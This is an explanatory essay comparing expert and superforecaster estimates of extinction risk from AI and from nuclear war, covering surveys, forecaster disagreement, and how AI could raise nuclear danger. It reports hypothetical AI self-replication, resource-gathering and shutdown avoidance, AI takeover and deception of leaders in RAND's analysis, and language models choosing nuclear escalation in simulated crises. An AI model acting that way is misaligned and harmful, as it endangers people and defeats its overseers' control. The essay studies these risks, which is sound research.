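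The AI experts expected a rise too, from about 0.04% a year before 2030 to 0.23% a year between 2030 and 2050. All participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If dangerous systems arrive sooner than they expected, the risk will rise sooner too, so the figures for 2030 are the most likely to be out of date.

### Severity explains most of the gap

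The two-step formula from the start can help explain why the superforecasters put nuclear war first for catastrophe and AI first for extinction. Dividing their extinction forecast for 2100 by their catastrophe forecast gives about 18% for AI, against the 2% already calculated for nuclear war. They thought an AI catastrophe was only about half as likely as a nuclear one but nearly ten times as likely to cause extinction, so their extinction forecast was about five times as high for AI.

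For the AI experts, the chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction is 25%, compared with 7% for the nuclear experts. The AI experts' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is also higher, at one and a half times the nuclear experts' estimate.

A difference in this direction makes sense because a war ends at some point, whereas an AI system that wanted people out of the way, or wanted the resources they live on, could keep going. Some participants replied that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, even for an AI, and that it would have little to gain from the effort of reaching people in remote places. Hadshar records both arguments. If the second is right, 18% is too high, and the two dangers are closer in their likelihood of causing extinction than forecast.

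Ratios of medians can be badly misleading, however. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 20%, and the chance of extinction at 0.9%, 0.02% and 0.4% respectively. The medians are 2% and 0.4%, which implies that a catastrophe would have a 20% chance of causing extinction. But the forecasters' own ratios are 90%, 1% and 2%, so the median forecaster puts that chance at 2%. In the tournament, the median of the forecasters' own ratios could be higher or lower than the ratio of the medians. Still, the ratio of the medians is higher for AI than for nuclear war among the superforecasters, among the experts and in the 2008 survey, and it would be surprising if this distortion had produced the same pattern three times.

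Another weakness of the expert figures is that only 13 nuclear experts and about 30 AI experts answered. They were different people, so their answers do not show how any one group ranks the dangers. Each group may also have overrated the danger it works on. Experts in other fields also answered the questions on nuclear war, which provides a partial check. Their median for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was also 8%, but for extinction it was 0.19%, about a third of the nuclear experts' figure. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the highest expert median for nuclear extinction, 0.7%, came from people who study existential risk in general.

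For both dangers, experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 seven or eight times as high as superforecasters did. For AI, most of that gap comes from the chance of a catastrophe, which the AI experts put between five and six times as high. For nuclear war, the nuclear experts put the chance of a catastrophe only twice as high, and most of the gap comes from the chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction.

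### How firm are such small numbers?

The 16 superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, who were best at predicting other people's answers, gave a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100. That is less than a quarter of the whole group's figure for AI, and only slightly above the 0.074% the whole group gave for nuclear war. Hadshar gives no nuclear figure for the 16 alone, so we don't know which danger they considered more likely.

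The separate forecasts also do not add up to the total. The superforecasters' median forecasts of extinction by 2100 from nuclear war, AI, pandemics and natural disasters such as asteroids add up to about 0.47%, while their median for extinction from any cause is 1%. The gap of about half a percentage point is larger than the figure for AI and about seven times the figure for nuclear war. Medians need not add up, and some participants may have had other causes in mind. Ezra Karger, who led the research, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events, and that the numbers could be too high or too low.

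After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. The median superforecaster then gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100. The same group had earlier given 0.225% for extinction caused by AI. The AI experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. Hadshar concludes that assuming AGI more than quadruples the superforecasters' estimate of extinction caused by AI.

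The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the later question did not name a cause. The tournament's superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1%, and its experts at 6%, without assuming anything about AGI. The later question produced the same figures. Participants probably had AI in mind when they answered it, but some or even all of the increase may come from the change in wording.

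Participants ranked the dangers differently when deciding where to put money and researchers than when forecasting catastrophe. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 and 100 new researchers among the dangers, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share of each. Nuclear war came first only in a question superforecasters answered after the tournament, about how to spend $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing on any of the dangers. One explanation is that the superforecasters thought nuclear war deserved more money in total but AI was more neglected, so they could consider nuclear war the likelier catastrophe and still want extra money to go to AI.

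Forecasters on Metaculus also seem to consider AI the most likely cause of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. That leaves about two points for nuclear war and all other causes combined.

### Individuals who disagree with Ord's ranking

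Garfinkel put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at 0.1% to 1%. Of Ord's estimates, he meaningfully disagreed only with the one for AI, though he said he would probably go lower on the other human-made dangers too. He thought it would be very hard to kill nearly everyone, and doubted that a collapse would be permanent. Complex civilisations have arisen independently several times, and people eventually rebuilt after the Bronze Age collapse and the fall of Rome.

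Garfinkel's range of 0.1% to 1% for AI is one to ten times Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war. That is much smaller than Ord's own hundredfold gap, but it doesn't make nuclear war the greater danger. If Garfinkel's figure for nuclear war is lower than Ord's, AI is further ahead. He considered even 0.1% to 1% more than high enough to justify a lot of work on AI.

LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, does appear to reverse this ranking. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, quotes him as calling AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", though he also says that any guess is a wild one. He may be comparing outcomes of different sizes. A nuclear holocaust usually means a war that kills a large part of humanity, whether or not anyone survives, while "doom" often means extinction. The XPT superforecasters thought AI extinction was about a tenth as likely as a nuclear catastrophe,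 so they could agree with LeCun's sentence and still rank AI first for extinction. Only his answers about extinction from each danger would show whether he disagrees with them.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, finds nuclear war and pandemics more tangible concerns than AI, though a danger can be easier to picture and still be less likely. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he argues that it would not be easy for AI to make people extinct. This argument concerns severity, the factor that puts AI ahead in the XPT.

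Others rank AI as the greater danger without giving a nuclear figure. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports an Anthropic safety researcher's estimate for the next ten years. That is more than 25 times the median superforecaster's 2022 estimate for the rest of the century.

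Axios also lists figures of 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Each is at least ten times the highest nuclear extinction figure in the first table, but not all of them are estimates of extinction. Amodei was estimating a "catastrophic outcome", and the low end of his range, 10%, is close to what the nuclear experts gave for a nuclear catastrophe. Hinton called such estimates a gut feeling. Journalists have good reason to quote people with striking answers, so a list like this is a poor sample of opinion.

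People who rank nuclear war against AI sometimes have different AI dangers in mind. In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* named nuclear war and AI as the two threats, out of 17, that could lead to human extinction by 2100. Euronews' headline, *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026), specifies malicious use. The journalist Williams (2026), in *Humanity could become extinct by 2100*, explains that the commission was worried about people using AI to develop biological weapons, and that it considered both threats unlikely. Someone could accept all of the commission's conclusions and still put the risk from misaligned AI at 0.01% or 50%.

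### What AI experts expected in 2026

The newest large survey is the ninth wave of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

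| Median expert's chance that AI causes a global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes the risk about 12 times as high by 2030 and five times as high by 2050 and 2100. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel said this is because fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

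Both experts and superforecasters thought a smaller AI disaster was far more likely than a global catastrophe. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. They most often pictured cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. Their estimates for a global catastrophe by 2050 were between 1% and 5%, so most of them thought such harm would stop far short of killing a tenth of humanity. Some expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before anything that large could happen.

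Even in the rapid scenario, the LEAP experts' 10% is lower than the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022 without a scenario. The panels consisted of different people, so this does not show that AI experts have become less worried. Those who signed up for a tournament about existential risk may have been more worried from the start.

The institute also asked about a global catastrophe from any cause. The median expert put the chance at 15% by 2100 if progress is rapid. To avoid the problem with dividing medians, the researchers divided each person's AI figure by that person's total. AI's median share was 67% if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

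There was no separate question about nuclear war, so subtraction can give only a rough idea of where it would rank. In the rapid scenario, 15% minus 10% leaves about five percentage points for everything except AI, including nuclear war and pandemics. In the slow scenario, a 2% risk that makes up 30% of the total implies a total of nearly 7%, which again leaves about five points. In the XPT, nuclear war made up about two-thirds of the superforecasters' catastrophe risk from named causes other than AI. Applying that share to the five points would put nuclear war at a little over 3%.

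On those borrowed figures, nuclear war is the likelier global catastrophe if AI progress is slow, at about 3% to AI's 2%, but AI is much likelier if progress is rapid, at 10% to 3%. If those are the only two scenarios, an AI catastrophe is more likely overall for anyone who gives rapid progress more than about a 15% chance. The 3% is weak because it combines the views of AI specialists in 2026 with those of generalists in 2022, and the 13 nuclear experts in the XPT thought 8% was closer to the truth. With 8% for nuclear war in both scenarios, AI would be the likelier catastrophe only if rapid progress had more than a 75% chance.

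The subtraction also assumes that each catastrophe has one cause. Some LEAP forecasters rejected that because they expected AI to become so involved in every risk that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the dangers that do not involve AI were large enough to count separately.

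## Why do the estimates disagree, and does a good record settle it?

Both groups in the 2022 tournament had reasons to listen to each other, yet four months of discussion did little to narrow their disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues would find this puzzling if participants had weighed evidence as Bayes' theorem prescribes. It is less puzzling to them if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and feel freer to do so when a forecast is so far ahead that they are unlikely to be embarrassed by being wrong.

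Two patterns in the forecasts fit this explanation. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. The first pattern is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who thinks AI is a threshold hazard should expect some ordinary years before the dangerous ones. The second is stronger evidence, because participants could earn money by guessing other people's answers correctly, but it may show only that worried people mostly talk to other worried people.

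Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, blamed the format. The debate covered 59 questions, and the organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15. He noticed no experts who knew much about machine learning, and he couldn't persuade superforecasters who suspected recent progress was hype to examine it closely. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes McCluskey's account in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) and adds that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before.

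Alexander doesn't think either group was incompetent. The groups gave similar answers where there was plenty of past data, as on global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency. They disagreed about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, where there is little past data and much depends on each forecaster's prior.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the organisers tried again with 22 people, this time only on AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study. It included 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction through AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which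 funded the study, recommended some of this group.

For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on a forum, and met in pairs every fortnight, usually with a moderator, to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They all estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

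| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

The ratio between the medians fell from 250 to about 170, but the debate explains little of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

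The study's definition left out futures in which AI takes control but the population and economy survive, which may have widened or narrowed the gap between the estimates. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the AI takeovers he expected.

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. When the organisers asked each group for the other side's best arguments, the answers were close to the lists each side gave for itself. But the sceptics' summary included nothing like the concerned group's argument that survival would require many things to go right, which is Soares's reply to Carlsmith. The sceptics' own list began with the claim that extinction would require many things to go wrong, so some of them may not have considered that survival can be split into steps too.

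The organisers also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, averaged over both possible answers.

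Part of the reason is that people who start with a very low estimate can't expect to move far, whatever question they choose. A consistent person's estimate today equals the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, a concerned participant at 25% might give a crux a 20% chance of coming out "yes", and expect to move to 6.2% if it did and 29.7% if it didn't, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. By the same rule, someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%.

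The two groups also differed on what evidence would change their minds. The most informative questions for the concerned group were mostly about alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. For the sceptics, they were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group would have changed its views much in response to progress in many AI abilities or AI's near-term effects on the economy. Both would have learned more from seeing their own peers change their minds than from either of these.

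The concerned group and the sceptics agreed more about the distant future than their headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Those outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being, so the two groups may have had different futures in mind.

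Much of their disagreement about this century is therefore about speed. The concerned group also gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the sceptics gave 1%, so they disagree about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the difference to broader views of the world. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, also traces the disagreement to underlying beliefs, in this case about cause and effect, and chiefly about whether designers can determine how a complex system behaves.

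None of this shows which side has the better arguments. The organisers chose the sceptics for their scepticism, so failing to persuade them is weaker evidence than failing to persuade superforecasters picked at random. The 2022 tournament included superforecasters with a wider range of opinions, but its debate was less thorough. Neither study put an unselected group through the longer discussion. Weak convergence is common in other fields too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had done joint research with their opponents. Only about 34% reported that beliefs had changed, while 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

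### The first 38 answers

If debate can't settle the matter, perhaps a record of accuracy can. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* (2025) compares them with the forecasts. These are the probabilities that participants had given to what AI went on to achieve:

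| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Progress was faster than either group expected, though the experts were less surprised. The superforecasters had predicted an olympiad gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030. The same rapid improvement in language models produced all four results, so they are not independent tests.

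Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, and there the experts were less accurate. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

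There is little evidence that superforecasters have beaten experts in the past, which weakens a common reason for preferring their lower figures. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* finds few earlier studies that test this. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well, and the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% is a misconception.

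The institute also compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their beliefs about risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. Skill might still matter for long-range forecasts, because luck affects anyone's score over 38 questions and could hide a modest link. But these results don't show that better forecasters are more worried or less worried about the risks.

Individual participants were clearly more accurate than a sample of the educated public, but they did not beat two rules that require no knowledge of the subject, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A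 rule that never predicts disaster will be right until a disaster happens, so its success over three years is no reason to trust it about extinction.

Judgement may be more useful over longer periods. Rosenberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts beat simple extrapolation on some political questions 25 years ahead, though these forecasts were far less accurate than the experts' two-year forecasts.

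The next large batch of answers is due in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. If he does, the experts will have given that outcome nine times the probability the superforecasters did, but if he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the outcome only 1.09 times the probability the experts did (0.99/0.91). Even survival to 2100 may settle little. The superforecasters put the chance of AI extinction at 0.38% and the AI experts put it at 3%, so the superforecasters will have given the correct outcome only 1.03 times the probability the AI experts did.

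### Are the numbers worth using?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore such figures. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can count similar past events, but none is similar enough to human extinction through AI. A forecaster can calculate from a trusted theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids, but no such theory covers AI and the institutions around it. The third way is personal judgement, which people normally trust only when the forecaster has a good record.

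Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that no record could be good enough. They consider two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. That forecaster may overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two forecasters' answers differ on only one event in a hundred, and the difference barely affects their scores. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common measure.

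A well-designed test could be much shorter. If both people answered the same questions, and all the events had true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand forecasts would be enough under the logarithmic scoring rule. But even a thousand good forecasts of rare events would not prove that the skill carries over to an unprecedented event.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published AI figures are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and because the forecasting community overlaps with groups worried about extinction. In the tournament's survey, 42% of experts but only 9% of superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger. Figures from Alexander suggest how much the choice of respondents can matter. In the summer of 2022, forecasters on Metaculus gave a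 30% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100, while the tournament's superforecasters gave 9%.

The tournament's medians are also now public, and they are an obvious guess for anyone who is scored reciprocally. Future forecasters may therefore agree more closely without having learned anything new.

The wording of a question can have an even larger effect. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction through AI, it fell from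 2% to 1 in 30 million.

Percentages may draw people towards numbers above 1%, while the lightning example may draw them towards tiny ones. Specialists with settled views and superforecasters used to probabilities would probably shift less than the public. But even a hundredfold reduction would leave the AI experts' estimate at 0.03%, down from 3%.

Modesty can also lead people to overestimate a risk. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years below 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. The man's ignorance does not make an eruption more likely. People who expect the future to resemble the present may instead underestimate a new danger. Narayanan and Kapoor leave such underestimates aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to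 restrict AI.

A government can't avoid estimating the risk, because a minister who refuses to name a probability still acts on an implicit one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the risk of a catastrophe whose cost the government puts at $100 trillion. The rule is worth having if the risk is above 0.02%, so a minister who accepts those figures and rejects the rule is acting as if the risk were lower. The rule would be worth having on both the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%, so their disagreement wouldn't affect this decision. If the rule cost $1 trillion, the threshold would be 2%, and the rule would be worth having on the concerned group's estimate but not on the sceptics'.

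Explicit numbers also let others see who has been right about AI's progress, as Hickman (2024) argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that she wrote while working at Metaculus. Aryeh Englander, commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, asks how they can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, and likely to increase the risk, if nobody can estimate the risk reliably. They recommend policies that would help even if the danger were negligible, and Englander answers that the policies should also help if the danger is high.

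Despite these replies, they are still right that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that the median of a few dozen guesses is a poor reason. The estimates are more useful for finding out which decisions depend on the disagreement than for settling it.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests reporting the strength of the evidence separately from the probability. His example is a six-sided die on which someone has seen one star and two blank faces, but not the other three. The evidence supports a confidence of only 1/6 in rolling a star, yet up to 4/6 of the faces could have stars. A person who must name a single probability might say 1/3. Similarly, a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe could come from strong evidence on both sides or from almost no evidence at all. Separate figures would show which, although a minister would still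 have to decide how much weight to give to ignorance.

### Do estimators treat the two dangers alike?

Another criticism is that estimators treat similar uncertainty differently for the two risks. They give nuclear war a tiny probability because nobody has shown how it would kill everyone, but they still worry about AI even though nobody has shown in detail how it would do so either. Ord is the most open to this criticism, since he put the risk from AI a hundred times higher than the risk from nuclear war and explained his low nuclear figure partly by the lack of a known pathway to extinction.

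The XPT figures give the charge less support. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, which is hard to reconcile with a general habit of rounding up the risk from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher ones for nuclear and biological weapons. That suggests people differ in how pessimistic they are overall, though it doesn't rule out a double standard that they all share.

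If there is one, it is probably in the step from catastrophe to extinction. The superforecasters' medians imply that a nuclear catastrophe would have about a 2% chance of leading to extinction, and an AI catastrophe about 18%. Using 18% for both would put the risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 0.7%, nearly twice their figure for AI. Using 2% for both would put the risk from AI at about 0.04%, roughly half their figure for nuclear war. On these medians, AI is the greater extinction risk only because the superforecasters treated this step so differently for the two.

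Some difference between the estimates is reasonable. Climate and crop models are uncertain, but they give an idea of how bad a nuclear winter could be, and the worst case that Xia and colleagues modelled still leaves about 1.4 billion people with food. No model sets a similar limit on what a hostile AI could do. That justifies a wider range of estimates for AI, but not necessarily higher estimates.

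The charge is stronger for permanent collapse, which the XPT's extinction figures do not cover. Crop models can't show whether the survivors of a nuclear war would rebuild, so a low estimate of that risk depends on judgement as much as any AI estimate does. Anyone who adds several percentage points to the AI risk for dangers nobody has thought of yet should be able to explain why such dangers add almost nothing to the nuclear risk.

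## Are the two risks separate?

The risks from nuclear war and AI are linked, although giving each its own figure makes them look unrelated. AI could help start a nuclear war, a hostile AI could use nuclear weapons, and a nuclear war would change who builds AI and when. Anyone who ranks the two figures or adds them together has to decide how to handle these links.

### How AI could make nuclear war more likely

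In 1983 Stanislav Petrov distrusted a computer that reported five American missiles. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) worries that a future officer might believe a similar false alarm. AI could detect missile launches faster than older systems, but developers would have to train it on simulated attacks, and an enemy might feed it false signals. Officers could develop automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine over their own judgement. Governments might also cut the number of officers on watch.

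Better warning systems could instead prevent a war by raising fewer false alarms. Horowitz thinks both outcomes are possible at different times, because people tend to trust a new technology too much at first and may later trust it too little. Armed forces have only begun to add modern AI to their nuclear systems, so there is hardly any evidence yet.

A computer deciding on its own to launch nuclear weapons is the least likely version of this danger. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, argues that no political leader would give up the most important decision of their life. American law calls for a human in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have authority to launch. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some promise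 of human control.

A human who makes the final decision may still rely on AI for advice. One reader of Singer's essay doubted that a leader would ignore an adviser that knew more than any person. The reader also thought governments might automate retaliation, as the Soviet Union did to some extent with its Perimeter system. By most accounts, Perimeter would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond.

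The public may not find out how much governments rely on AI in nuclear command. Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, asked professional forecasters whether neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, would become an essential part of nuclear command systems by 2028, with public reports confirming it by 2038. The median answers were 20% for the United States and 15% for China. One forecaster thought China had a 70% chance of doing it but only a 15% chance of being found out, which gives about 10%, so a forecast can be low mainly because the forecaster expects secrecy.

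AI could also threaten a country's second-strike capability, its ability to hit back after a nuclear attack. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that deterrence depends mainly on this capability. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a country with a large lead in AI could undermine a rival's second-strike capability by the mid-2030s. Radar satellites might find submarines and mobile launchers, underwater drones might follow the submarines, and interceptors in space might stop any missiles that survived the first strike.

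All this is possible in principle today but far too expensive. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile that takes a $10 million interceptor to stop. If AI did most of the design and engineering, he suggests, the interceptor might cost $100,000, making defence cheaper than attack. But that would require a hundredfold fall in cost. He forecasts only a tenfold fall, which would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile. The attacker would also need nearly every part of the plan to work at once.

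Fear of such a breakthrough could be dangerous long before anyone achieves it. A government that expects to lose its deterrent might build more warheads, prepare to launch on warning, sabotage a rival's AI training or even bomb the rival's data centres. Horowitz expects countries that doubt their second-strike forces to take more risks with AI in their nuclear systems. One country's lead in AI could therefore push another to automate those systems carelessly, even if every AI system did what its makers wanted.

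### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have tested how AI systems behave when they advise or play the leaders of nuclear-armed states. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves. Each model led one of two fictional powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes an "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one.

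At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. That may slightly overstate actual use, because Payne counted every move at or above that level, including threats of larger strikes. Models reached all-out nuclear war only three times, twice because an accident had pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the action it chose. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but crossed the tactical threshold in every game with a time limit.

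The rules explain some of this. On each turn, the more aggressive side gained territory, and it gained more when the gap in aggression was larger. A model trying to win therefore had a strong reason to escalate and little reason to concede. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings, and that he could not fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them.

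Jensen and colleagues got a very different result by asking single questions instead of running a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and eight models gave around 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and chose either to use or to threaten to use them in 8% to 23%, depending on the model.

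Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave models one final move in a game where launching guaranteed victory and the enemy could not retaliate. The instructions said nothing about civilians or morality. GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies:

| Study | What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it went nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question with five options | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
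| Payne | A game of about 16 turns | Tactical level or higher in 64% of games |
| Touchent | One last move, with victory certain after a launch | Launch in 93–100% of runs |

A longer game gives a player more chances to use a weapon. A player with a 2% chance of using one on each of 16 turns would use one at least once in 28% of games. The rest of the difference probably comes from the rules and the wording, so none of these percentages measures how likely the model would be to recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

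Even small changes affected the answers. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers agreed 43% of the time. In Touchent's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched an unnecessary strike in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. With the English prompt, telling it to do its analysis in English raised the rate to 93%, while the rate was 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese.

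Neither Jensen and colleagues nor Touchent tested people on their scenarios, so their results cannot show whether human advisers would be more cautious or more consistent. The studies do give a practical reason for concern about AI advice, because a leader who asked only once could get a recommendation that would have been different a minute later, and would have no way of knowing.

### Could an AI use nuclear weapons to end humanity?

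RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined this possibility. Vermeer, who led the work, and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival. They then tried to disprove it by examining scenarios involving nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate heating of the planet. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

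The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes the three ways RAND researchers thought AI might bring about nuclear war. A government could make AI part of its decision-making, an AI could deceive leaders with propaganda or false sensor data, or an AI could break into the command systems. The researchers found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" through any of the three.

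Their main reason was that the weapons have limited power. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all 12,000 or so warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. Even if the AI targeted the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

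An AI that tried to cause human extinction through nuclear war would still have to find and kill the survivors. RAND's researchers thought it would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to deceive or persuade people, and the ability to survive without human maintenance. Surviving without maintenance would be especially hard after a nuclear war, which would wreck much of what the AI runs on, including power grids and data centres.

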